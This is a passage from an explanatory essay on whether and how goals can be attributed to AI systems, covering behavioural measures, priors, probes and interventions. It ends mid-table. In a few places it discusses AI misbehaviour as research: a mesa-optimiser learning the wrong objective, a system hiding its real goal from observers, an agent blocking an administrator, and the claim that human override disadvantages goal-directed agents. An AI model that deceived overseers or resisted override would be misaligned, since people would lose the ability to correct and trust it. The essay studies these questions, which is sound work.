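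On a grid with one piece of cheese and nothing else to eat, all the goals in the mouse example can predict the same moves and get the same score. But an experimenter could try to tell these goals apart by swapping the cheese for a different piece, feeding the mouse beforehand, or offering it some bread. Rajcic and Søgaard raise questions of this kind themselves, and many have answers that don't depend on who is asking. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer sees everything relevant and is free to design new environments, and if the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly. Real systems don't meet these conditions, so some doubt will remain. Still, much of the granularity problem is a lack of evidence about the agent's goal, which is different from there being no fact about what that goal is.

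No experiment would settle some of the other questions they ask. If a mouse wants cheese with olives but never cheese alone, does it want cheese? How badly does it have to want it? An observer who knows exactly when the mouse eats cheese can predict what it will do without answering these questions.

#### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the measures fail when agents model each other. They imagine two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they move at the same time. If they are competing and the first mouse sees the second turn away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the second is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the second mouse expects the first to do, which depends on what the first expects the second to do, and so on. People seem to manage only two or three levels of this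 reasoning. Game theorists have methods for finding stable combinations of strategies, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the modeller has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

This is a serious practical problem, since AI agents increasingly deal with people and with each other. But a quantity that nobody can calculate may still be objective, like the number of grains of sand on a beach. The regress can also be avoided in some cases. An observer who has recorded how one mouse responds to each thing the other does can treat the first mouse as part of the second's surroundings, like the ice, and calculate the second's score in the usual way. That score would hold only as long as the first mouse kept responding as before.

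#### Simulations instead of scores

Rajcic and Søgaard propose putting AI agents in realistic simulations and observing their behaviour instead of trying to detect their goals. Researchers could observe how persistent an agent is, how it responds to norms and how its behaviour changes under different constraints, without attributing intentions to it. Rajcic and Søgaard prefer this to studies in which people read an agent's written reasoning for signs of unwanted goals, because those studies rely on the readers' judgement and on imagined harms.

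They admit that a simulation is informative only if it resembles the world in which people will use the system, which keeps changing. Persistence also depends on what the observer takes the agent to be doing. A mouse that tries one corridor after another counts as persistent if the observer sees it as looking for a way to the cheese, but erratic if the observer tracks only which way it turns. Researchers who want to score persistence would therefore have to make some of the same choices as before. Simulations are more helpful for finding out what an agent does, such as whether it blocks an administrator, because nobody has to decide what it was aiming at.

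### Velocity is relative too

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, and Rajcic and Søgaard deny that goal-directedness can be an objective measure. Neither claim follows just from the fact that something is relative to a frame. If a passenger walks forward at 2 metres per second on a train that is travelling at 30, the passenger's speed is 2 relative to the train and 32 relative to the ground. Nobody concludes that speed is a matter of opinion. Anyone can convert one answer into the other by adding or subtracting the speed of the train. Some things also come out the same in both frames. If two passengers walk towards each other, people on the train and on the platform will agree about how fast the gap is closing and whether they will collide. (Near the speed of light the conversion rule is more complicated, and different quantities stay the same.)

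Physicists and philosophers describe such cases using groups of symmetry transformations, which sort things into classes whose members are equivalent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking*). The passenger's two speeds are equivalent in this sense because they describe one motion. Debs and Redhead (2007), in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention*, argue that physics depends on conventions but may still produce objective representations of reality.

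Like a velocity once a reference frame is chosen, a goal-directedness score is definite once an observer has fixed the goal, the variables and the baseline. Given those choices, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats whoever does the calculation. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) makes the same point about beliefs. Whether a particular interpretation fits a system has a definite answer, although the system's dynamics don't show which of the fitting interpretations is correct. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves describe the measures as showing a fit between a model and a system, which is compatible with this, since a fit can depend on both without being a matter of opinion.

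Conversion between frames is much less developed. Rescaling a utility function, a simple case, leaves MEG unchanged. Kenton and colleagues also describe how, if a modeller leaves out a goal variable, the procedure treats the variables that directly affect it as goals instead, and if the modeller leaves out a decision variable, the variables it directly affects become the decisions. This explains how the thermometer's role changes from model to model, but it is far from a general rule for converting between frames.

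There may be no general rule to find. In the classical theory of rational choice, someone who knows all of an agent's preferences can work out its utilities up to fairly simple transformations, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. McGregor and colleagues point out that this doesn't seem to hold when an observer has to infer goals and beliefs together from behaviour. Many combinations fit the same behaviour, and they can be very different in kind. One observer might say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, and another that, like the circling triangle, it believes it must never depart from its pattern. Both descriptions fit everything the thermostat does, but they share its policy rather than a goal.

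*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as anything that responds to observations with actions, and an environment as anything that responds to actions with observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" converts one description exactly into another, but it also turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. For example, a thermostat receives temperatures and sends out heating signals, while the room receives heating signals and sends out temperatures. Under this very thin definition, the thermostat is the agent only because we call its outputs actions. The definition doesn't mention goals, though, so the swap doesn't show that attributing a goal to the room would be as useful for prediction as attributing one to the thermostat.

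Physics also specifies which reference frames are allowed, but nobody has done this for goals. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof of their claim to future work. They also say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though they mention the option of following Dennett and choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. If some frames are better than others by such a standard, the choice is arbitrary only in the weaker sense that the system itself doesn't determine it.

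A conclusion can sometimes hold across many frames even if nobody knows which frame is best. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of a human override is a disadvantage for an agent with any goal that meets certain conditions. If so, observers who disagree about a system's goal can still agree about the disadvantage, but they would first have to agree that the system has a goal that meets those conditions.

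### Useful with its assumptions stated

*The Veto Variable* also replies to the worry that attributing a goal is only interpretation. It argues that a measure such as MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes a similar position on agents in general. Its definition of an agent depends on several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and it compares systems only when those choices match.

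Rajcic and Søgaard partly accept this reply. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided and say they are "amenable" to treating them as one more tool. They ask researchers to state their modelling assumptions prominently and to use the methods only in suitable settings. For the mouse, a researcher would report 0.19 nats of goal-directedness towards getting the cheese, and would state that the baseline was guessing between two directions and that the cheese was equally likely to be on either side of the grid. Another researcher could then repeat the calculation with a different goal or baseline and see how much the result changed.

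Stating the assumptions also makes it easier to see when two measures are suited to different questions. A thermostat can have the maximum MEG for keeping a room near the right temperature, yet by Kenton and colleagues' test it isn't an agent unless the observer includes its designers. The goal is enough to predict whether the heating will come on tonight. The test is needed when someone plans to replace the heater with a cooler, because the thermostat will then switch the cooler on whenever the room gets cold.

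## The argument that goals lie in a system's internal workings

MEG and the probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate depend only on what a system does. Two systems that would act alike in every situation get the same score, even if one plans its moves and the other looks them up in a list. Some philosophers and AI researchers object that whether a system has a goal depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

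### A machine that looks up its answers

The best-known argument of this kind, from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), is about intelligence. Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which at least one side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The programmers might give the machine a consistent personality by writing its replies as one particular person would.

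The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who might seem like a genius to anyone who saw only the moves.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He rules out only some kinds of processing, such as looking up stored replies, and doesn't require an intelligent system to work like a human brain. He imagines Martians who behave as we do but process information quite differently, and thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

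The same argument works for goals. One chess machine might look up the best move for every position in a stored table, while another works it out. We can predict both machines' moves equally well by assuming that they want to win, so any score based on behaviour would give them the same rating. Dennett's view that goals are real patterns seen from a stance gives no obvious reason to separate them either. But someone persuaded by Block would say that only the second machine is trying to win, and that the table records the results of somebody else's thinking.

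Block considers the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred of them. That makes

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since his target is a claim about what intelligence is. His opponents could add that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion, but then they would be setting a condition on how it works inside, which is what he wanted them to accept.

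The lookup table is a good objection to a definition, but it is less relevant to real AI. Nobody will ever build a table of that size, so a system that converses well about everything must be using a more compact method. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, has far fewer weights than there are positions in Go, so it has to rely on regularities that many positions share. Good behaviour in enough different situations is therefore evidence that a system isn't just looking up answers, although it doesn't show what the system does instead.

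### Systems that search for ways to meet an objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Under this definition, behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

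Training a neural network is a search for weights that do well on some measure. The resulting network may also be an optimiser, which Hubinger and colleagues call a *mesa-optimiser*. Its objective can differ from the one its designers trained it on. Suppose they train a network to reach the exits of mazes, and every exit happens to have a green door. The network might learn to search for routes to green doors, and nobody would notice until a maze had a green door somewhere other than the exit.

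By this definition, the chess table isn't an optimiser, because it never compares one move with another. AlphaGo's policy network may not be one either, even though we can predict its moves well by assuming it wants to win.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls the definition a promising start but thinks it is hard to say what "explicitly represents" means, since it is unclear what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. He also objects that the definition doesn't distinguish people from gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, even though people plan ahead and gradient descent makes one small local improvement after another.

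Even so, Ngo thinks that we need an account of the cognition behind goals and that the intentional stance doesn't supply one. In his view, the stance helps only an observer who already knows which goals a system is likely to have, as we do with other people and with machines built for a familiar purpose. We don't have that knowledge about a network with a trillion weights, and we can't just assume that it has goals like ours, because we wanted to use the theory to find out whether it does. Utility functions don't help much, since almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Ngo adds that a system can try to achieve something without taking the best actions for it, so we have to look at how it thinks to find out what it is trying to do.

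That last reason has weakened since Ngo gave it. MEG, which came later, allows for every level of success at a goal, and Dennett's observer was always free to expect mistakes. Ngo's point about prior knowledge still holds. It matches Shimi's worry about the hand-picked list of balloons, and nobody has such a list for a large language model.

Ngo suggests describing goal-directed systems by six traits, each of which comes in degrees.

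| Trait | What the system does | A case where it is weak or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that leaves itself out of its picture of the world |
| Planning | Considers many courses of action, including long ones | A question-answerer that can only split questions into smaller ones |
| Consequentialism | Judges plans by their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever happens |
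| Scale | Takes account of effects far away or far in the future | A system that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person torn between conflicting desires |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plan when circumstances change | A system that can carry out a plan but not rethink it |

A calculator probably has none of these traits, while a satnav is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Ngo presents the list as an account of cognition, but an observer could test some of the traits from outside, for example by closing a road to see whether a satnav can change its plan. So in practice his approach is closer to the behavioural one than his criticism of the intentional stance suggests.

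### Whether behaviour alone could be enough

Shimi criticised the method of Orseau and colleagues, but still argued that goal-directedness should depend on behaviour alone. Researchers care about goal-directedness, he wrote, because they want to predict whether an AI will be safe and how well it will perform. Both depend only on what the AI does, so its goal-directedness should too. He compared this to predicting whether someone will punch you. If they would act the same way whether they were angry or only pretending, the difference doesn't matter for the prediction. By "behaviour" he meant what a system would do in all possible situations, which nobody could observe in full.

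One reader replied that this conclusion doesn't follow. Even if safety depends only on behaviour, goal-directedness might be a cause of that behaviour and also depend on other things. Similarly, a doctor who cares only about symptoms can still define measles by the virus that causes them. The reader also said we need a concept of goals that fits humans, since the point of the research is to build AI that does what people want, and that an AI without goals could still be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. Shimi accepted most of these criticisms but thought it was better to start with systems simpler than humans.

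Ngo doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but think differently, unless one of them was an infinite look-up table. He compared designing a concept around such a case to building a rocket with a concept of length that would still work at the speed of light. But real observers see a system in a limited number of situations and have to guess how it would behave in others. The full AlphaGo system searches through possible games before it moves, whereas one of its networks can play well without that search. An observer would have difficulty telling the two apart by watching them play, but someone who knew which was which could better predict their moves in new positions.

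Shimi later accepted part of this argument. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he calls his earlier ideas confused. He still thinks that what matters is a range of possible behaviours, and that even a definition based on structure would have to pick out systems that behave in certain ways. But he says that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its structure, because there may be no other practical way to find out what it will do. A reader asked about a system that hides its goal by temporarily behaving as though it had a different one. Shimi answered that he wasn't sure anyone could detect the deception, but that the system would have to pursue its real goal eventually. A company may have to decide whether to release the system before then.

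Some of this dispute is about what to call goal-directedness. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* separates a behavioural sense from a mechanistic one, using an example from computer science. An automaton is a simple abstract machine that moves between states as it reads symbols. A deterministic automaton always has one possible next state, while a non-deterministic one can have several. Since a deterministic automaton can imitate a non-deterministic one, the same machine can be non-deterministic in its behaviour and deterministic in its mechanism. Once both facts are stated, there is nothing left to argue about. The chess table could likewise be goal-directed in its behaviour but not in its mechanism.

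### Representations and dispositions in language models

A language model's internal states might represent the world without guiding the model's behaviour towards any goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask both whether language models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They find strong evidence that the models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require.

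One of the main examples is Othello-GPT, a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet the model learned to predict legal moves. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

That doesn't prove that the model keeps track of the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, its activations might contain only a record of the moves, and the probe might have learned enough Othello to work out the board from that record. Or the activations might contain the board in a form that the model never uses. To rule out these possibilities, the researchers edited the activations to change what was on a square. The model's predictions changed as they should if it were using the board to choose its moves.

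Other research comes closer to finding a goal. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry, activity corresponding to possible rhymes appears before it writes the line that ends with one of them. So the model has something like a goal for the line before writing it, although this plan covers only one line of a poem.

The evidence about dispositions is more mixed. Coding agents split a task into parts, write code, run tests and try again when the tests fail, behavior that is naturally described in terms of beliefs and desires. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the user supplies the goal, and that the agents they discuss start each session with no memory of the last. They consider instability a more serious problem, since slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently.

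There are two possible explanations for why a model gives different users different answers. Each conversation might contain a separate agent, as on the virtual instance view. Or the model might have one lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers might vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. Both explanations predict that answers will vary, so more examples of varying answers won't show which is right. Evidence from inside the model might, for example if the same internal state guided its answers across very different conversations.

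Goldstein and Levinstein think evidence about a model's internal workings will mostly help people who hold that beliefs and desires are internal states with the right causes and effects. Researchers can inspect every number in a language model, which they can't do with a brain, but they still have to work out what the numbers mean.

### Looking for goals with classifiers

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness from the activations of Llama 2 7B, an older language model from Meta. They reasoned that a system rewarded in only a few situations has to look further ahead than one rewarded all the time, so sparse rewards should produce more goal-directed behaviour. To apply this idea, they trained copies of the model on maths problems. For some copies, every word or word fragment in a text counted towards the training score, while for others only one or ten random ones did. A classifier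 then learned to distinguish the two kinds of copy by their activations.

The classifier also worked, with some noise, on copies that Xu and Rivera had trained on a different collection of maths problems. It scored copies trained on one word per text highest, those trained on ten words lower, and those trained on every word lowest. It got this order right even when it had learned only from the ten-word and every-word copies.

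The experiment shows that a training method can leave a recognisable trace inside a model, but it is less clear that the trace has anything to do with goals. Predicting one random word is the same kind of task as predicting all of them and doesn't obviously require the model to look further ahead, but it gives the model less feedback from each text. The classifier may only have learned to recognise copies that had received less feedback. Xu and Rivera could check this by giving both kinds of copy the same total amount of feedback and seeing whether the classifier could still tell them apart.

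#### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard got a negative result from a simpler experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then used another classifier to predict, from each network's weights, which task it had learned. Although both tasks were easy enough for the networks to learn, the classifier did no better than chance. A non-linear classifier also failed.

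They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, and that a network can realise the same goal in so many ways that most pairs of goals can't be told apart by examining the network's internals.

A network with two weights shows how this could happen. Suppose it multiplies its input by a and then by b. It turns x into 6x if the weights are 2 and 3 or −2 and −3, and into −6x if they are 2 and −3 or −2 and 3. You can't tell which function the network computes from either weight alone, and no linear classifier can separate the two functions from a and b, but multiplying a by b gives the answer immediately.

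Each network's weights contained the information about which task it had learned, but not in a form that a linear classifier could use. A network's weights and layout determine everything it will do, so if two networks behave differently, the difference must be somewhere in their weights. Testing each of the thousand networks on points from both tasks would probably have shown which one it had learned. The experiment therefore shows only that these classifiers couldn't find the difference, not that nobody could. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier might explain the failure, but think this unlikely because both kinds failed.

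The result also doesn't carry over easily to AI agents. Raw weights are usually harder to interpret than the activations that Xu and Rivera used. A network that sorts points also isn't pursuing an outcome, so the experiment tested whether classifiers could recognise a learned task rather than a goal. The result does suggest, more narrowly, that a probe trained to recognise a goal in one network may fail to recognise the same goal in another.

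Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system. A mouse might reliably find cheese while knowing only that it is looking for something yellow, so nothing inside it would represent cheese. They mention research on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task, whatever the goal was. A scientist who searched those brains for a representation of the final goal might find none, even though the mice kept reaching that goal.

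These examples count against the idea that every goal has a label inside the system. But looking inside can still be useful. Someone who discovered that the first mouse was looking for something yellow could predict that it would also run to a yellow sponge.

### What the gridworld model knew about its maze

Because their behavioural tests had left the goals of GPT-OSS-20B uncertain, Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model for a map of its surroundings and plans for reaching the goal square. The model performed steadily on rotated and reflected grids, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But it also sometimes collected a key when it didn't need one, and its moves don't show whether the key was one of its goals or it falsely believed that it needed the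 key.

The type of probe strongly affected how much of a map the researchers found. On eleven-by-eleven grids, a non-linear probe identified 75.7 per cent of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. A linear probe can only add up activations with different weights, while a non-linear one can combine them in more complicated ways. Someone who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model had hardly any map.

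A probe that performs better doesn't necessarily give a truer answer. A more flexible probe can find information in a more complicated form, but it can also do more of the computation itself. That is a particular concern here because the prompt contained the entire grid as text, so some trace of it was likely to remain in the activations whether or not the model used it. Finding a board inside Othello-GPT is more impressive because that model had to work out the board from a list of moves.

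The probes' accuracy also depended on when they were applied. The map probe was right about 75 per cent of squares just before the model began reasoning in text, and about 60 per cent just after the reasoning. The probe for the model's plans became more accurate. Its best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model shifts from a broad picture of the maze to its next step. To check whether the plan probe was solving the maze by itself, they compared probes of different sizes. A larger probe should have been better at solving the maze, but the four-layer version did no better overall than the two-layer one.

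#### How well the map explains mistakes

About 58 per cent of the mistaken moves would have been right on the recovered map, but this figure is hard to interpret because the chance of a random move being right depends on the walls. In open space, the goal usually lies diagonally from the model, so two of the four directions bring it closer and a random move has nearly an even chance of being right. In a maze with a single route, the chance is about one in four. By these rough standards, the 88 per cent on grids with few walls is well above chance, but the 37 per cent on the most maze-like grids is not much above it.

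If the recovered map showed exactly what the model believed, it should predict the model's moves better than the real grid does. Averaged over the different grid sizes, about 87 per cent of the moves were right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues think this may be because the probe often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, and they had kept only the most likely one. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the recovered maps accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did. This fits their explanation, but some improvement was probably inevitable, since a move is more likely to suit at least one of ten possible maps than a single map. Much the same problem arises when an observer allows more candidate goals to explain a system's behaviour.

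### Editing the system to see what changes

Causal interventions would make the results depend less on the probe. If researchers edit a model's activations and the model starts heading for a different square, something they changed was guiding it, whichever probe they used to decide what to edit.

For example, Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe to recover the board accurately from Othello-GPT's activations. Later researchers recovered it with a linear probe by classifying each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Only the observers' categories had changed. But Li and colleagues' edits to the model's activations had already shown that it used its representation of the board, even though they had described that representation in less convenient terms.

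There is no equivalent evidence for GPT-OSS-20B. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with activations for a grid in which the goal or the model was on a different square. This had no effect when they did it at a single layer, in the places where the probes had found the map. The model's moves changed only when they edited every layer at once, either where the model takes in the grid or immediately before it chooses a move. Replacing everything where it takes in the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid, so the model would be expected to move differently. The 75.7 per cent therefore measures what the probe could recover, and nobody knows how much of that map the model uses.

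*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal. In the gridworld, changing where the model thinks the goal square is would test only its representation of the maze. To test the goal itself, researchers would have to leave that representation unchanged and change what the model is heading for, perhaps so that it walked past the goal square to get the useless key. They would also have to predict how a model that wanted the key would move, which means taking the intentional stance towards it.

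## How much the verdict depends on the observer's assumptions

Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement of agency depends on choices that the system itself doesn't determine. Some of these choices affect the verdict much more than others. Enough evidence will usually overcome a sceptical prior, but it may never correct for a model class that leaves out the right description. Changing the variables changes what the observer is measuring.

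### Starting from a sceptical prior

Orseau and colleagues gave "agent" and "device" equal prior probabilities. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description won by 6.85 nats and the probability of "agent" rose to over 99.8 per cent. Suppose another observer thinks that only one in a thousand things moving around a grid is an agent. This observer starts with odds of 1 to 999, and the same evidence multiplies them by about 944:

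(1 / 999) × 944 ≈ 0.945

Odds of 0.945 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 49 per cent, so the same short run leaves one observer nearly certain and the other undecided.

If another run brings a further 6.85 nats, the sceptic's odds rise to about 890 to 1 in favour of "agent". Someone who began at a million to one against would need three such runs to reach about 840 to 1 in favour. The sceptical prior subtracts a fixed 6.9 nats from the total, no matter how much evidence accumulates. The weights on individual goals work the same way. Giving the magenta balloon a weight of 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 4 subtracts 3.2 nats, however long the record.

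The extra runs have to be as informative as the original one, and repeating a route usually isn't. The robot's ten moves east gave odds of 6.5 to 1 that it was an agent. Ten more moves east would multiply those odds by only about 3.2, because by then the device mixture also predicts eastward moves well.

### When the right description isn't on the list

On one path that Orseau and colleagues tested, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards the green one before reaching the first. They scored the path with the usual devices and with two kinds of agent.

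| Description | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Device | 64.49 |
| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.14 |
| Agent that can switch goals | 30.30 |

If the observer assumes that agents keep the same goal throughout, "device" is favored by 27.7 nats, or odds of about a trillion to one. If the observer assumes that agents can switch goals, "agent" is favored by 34.2 nats, or about 700 trillion to one. To get the same reversal from the prior alone, the observer would have to change the prior odds by a factor of about 7 × 10²⁶.

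Allowing for goal switches adds only a small log-probability penalty. In the model, the triangle drops its current goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). A switch at step 20 therefore adds a penalty of about 4.4 nats, of which 3.0 are for switching at that step and 1.4 are for choosing among four balloons. If the triangle never switches, the penalty over 66 steps is at most 4.2 nats. If it does switch, the penalty is much larger for an observer who assumes a fixed goal, because every step towards the abandoned balloon then counts as a mistake.

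Orseau and colleagues had a reason to try this model, since earlier research on how people interpret movement had stressed that people often change goals partway. They also report that it made little difference on their other paths. But they gave only agents the freedom to change partway. The devices still reacted to one remembered move and the cell ahead, and nobody knows how well a device that could change its rule partway would have done.

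More data may not settle a disagreement of this kind. Suppose a robot has a red charger and a blue charger. Each morning a coin toss decides which charger goes on the left, and the robot alternates between the colours from day to day. One observer compares the hypothesis that the robot chooses at random with two possible goals, always red and always blue. Over 100 days, each goal matches the robot's choice 50 times, and after averaging over error rates, the observer finds odds of 8 to 1 in favour of random choice. After 1,000 days, the odds are 25 to 1. An observer who also allows the goal of alternating has, after the first 100 days, more than 60 nats of evidence that the robot is an agent.

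The observer with the shorter list has in effect given "alternating" a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. The coin toss wins the comparison but predicts the robot no better than chance, which is a warning sign. An observer who looks only at the gap between the two scores, and not at how good either is, will miss it.

### Allowing every possible rule

Adding hypotheses is cheap, since doubling the number of equally likely goals costs only 0.69 nats. So why not allow everything? In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over every rule that a computer could follow. A rule gets the weight 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. Orseau and colleagues consider using this prior for devices. If some rule d* of length ℓ describes the system correctly, then

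−ln M_d(y | x) ≤ −ln d*(y | x) + ℓ ln 2

The mixture therefore trails a correct 100-bit rule by at most 69 nats in total, even over a million steps. However, no computer can calculate this mixture exactly.

The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Solomonoff's prior needs a *universal* language, one in which a programmer can write an interpreter for any other. If an interpreter for a rival language takes k bits, then every rule in the rival language has a translation at most k bits longer. This is the idea behind the *invariance theorem*. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) states it for description lengths, which differ between two universal languages by at most a constant that depends only on the languages. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives a version for probabilities:

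c × M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C × M_U(x)

Here M_U and M_V are the probabilities that languages U and V assign to the data x, and the constants c and C do not depend on x. A disagreement about languages therefore behaves like a disagreement about priors, in that it has a fixed maximum size and enough evidence can outweigh it.

With a 1,000-bit interpreter, that maximum is 693 nats, about a hundred times the evidence from the magenta run. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) warns that invariance is far from showing that two such priors make the same predictions. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the predictions converge as data accumulate, but those of computable approximations do not always converge. Observers can run only the approximations, so they may not be able to rely on this convergence.

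*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice of language can badly distort a measure of intelligence. The measure averages a system's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior that depends on the language. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior brings the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. That prior gives a large weight to an environment that permanently punishes any departure from the policy.

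Allowing only natural languages, without such tricks built in, would require a definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter report that the most notable attempt at one failed because the mathematical object it required doesn't exist. Another proposal is to require a short interpreter in some reference language, but someone still has to choose that language. Leike and Hutter's results concern intelligence, but a universal version of the agent-or-device comparison would rely on the same kind of weights.

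### Turning agents into devices

A universal model class creates a further problem for that comparison. For example, the agent description might be "it works out the shortest route to the magenta balloon and follows it". A programmer can write a planning program that has the balloon as its goal and prints the next move. That program is a rule from inputs to outputs, so it is a device, and it makes exactly the same predictions as the agent description.

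The device's description is longer only because it has to include the planner. If the planner takes 500 bits to describe, the evidence can never favor agents over devices by more than 347 nats, however long the observer watches. A margin that large would still be overwhelming. But in a language with a built-in command for planning, the limit could shrink to almost nothing, and the observer could learn little from the comparison.

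A *speed prior* makes this imitation more expensive by penalising computing time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a version that gives a program p the weight

2^−ℓ(p) / t(p)

where t(p) is the number of steps it takes to produce the data. A program that runs a million times slower loses 13.8 nats, about the same as if it were 20 bits longer. A device that plans now has to pay for its planning, while one that turns at walls pays very little.

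Penalizing computing time is closer to Dennett's reason for taking the intentional stance. An observer who ignores computing time is like Nozick's Martian, for whom a laborious prediction is as good as a quick one. But people differ in how much they can calculate, so the penalty makes the verdict depend partly on the observer's own limits. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and mention priors that depend on an observer's computing power and knowledge of the world.

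The speed prior also weakens the invariance theorem, because the effect of changing languages is no longer a constant. One computer may need far more steps than another to do the same work, and the gap can grow with the size of the job. If a program that takes t steps on one machine takes t² on another, switching to the slower machine lowers the log prior by a further 6.9 nats for a thousand-step program and 13.8 nats for a million-step program. The speed prior also favours agents, so Orseau and colleagues suggest counting the length of every goal twice.

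### What the observer chooses to measure

MEG requires the observer to specify which variables the goal might concern, but it doesn't require a prior over programs. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the observer allows enough utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions.

Suppose a chatbot always picks the word it considers most probable from a vocabulary of 50,000. One utility function assigns 1 to the exact text the chatbot writes in reply to each prompt and 0 to everything else. An observer who assumes this is the chatbot's goal predicts every word, so the chatbot gets the highest possible score of ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats per word. A chatbot that answered every question with the same line of nonsense would get the same score. Scoring a chatbot against its own text therefore shows that it is predictable, but not what it is trying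 to achieve. An observer would learn more from variables outside the text, such as whether a user's program runs afterwards.

Leaving out a variable can also lower an agent's goal-directedness score. Suppose a booking agent sends customers to whichever city they ask for, and half ask for Paris and half for Rome. If the observer records only the destination, no preference for either city predicts the bookings better than a coin toss, so the agent scores zero. If the observer also records the request, the goal "book what the customer asked for" predicts every booking, and the agent scores 0.69 nats. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about any system that takes its goal from an instruction.

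The verdict also depends on how much detail the observer records. For example, a robot might move towards its charger half the time and otherwise pick one of the other three directions at random. An observer who records all four directions gives it a score of 0.14 nats, because chance would produce the right move only a quarter of the time. If the observer records only whether the robot moved towards the charger, the score is zero, because chance between two options would also produce the right move half the time.

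These scores won't converge with further observation. After a year of bookings, the destination-only score would still be zero. That would correctly indicate that the agent doesn't prefer one city, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the agent has no goal.

### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Even observers who agree about all of this can attribute different goals. Abel and colleagues cite a classical result, going back to Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng's work on inferring rewards from behaviour, that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with whatever a system does. Every system therefore passes a test that requires only that some goal fit its behaviour. Like Shimi's goal that values every outcome equally, the zero reward causes few problems for measures based on prediction.

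*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) raises a harder problem. It splits an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the system wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into actions and includes all the system's biases and mistakes. Here are four explanations of a mouse that always runs to the cheese.

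| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | Takes the best move |
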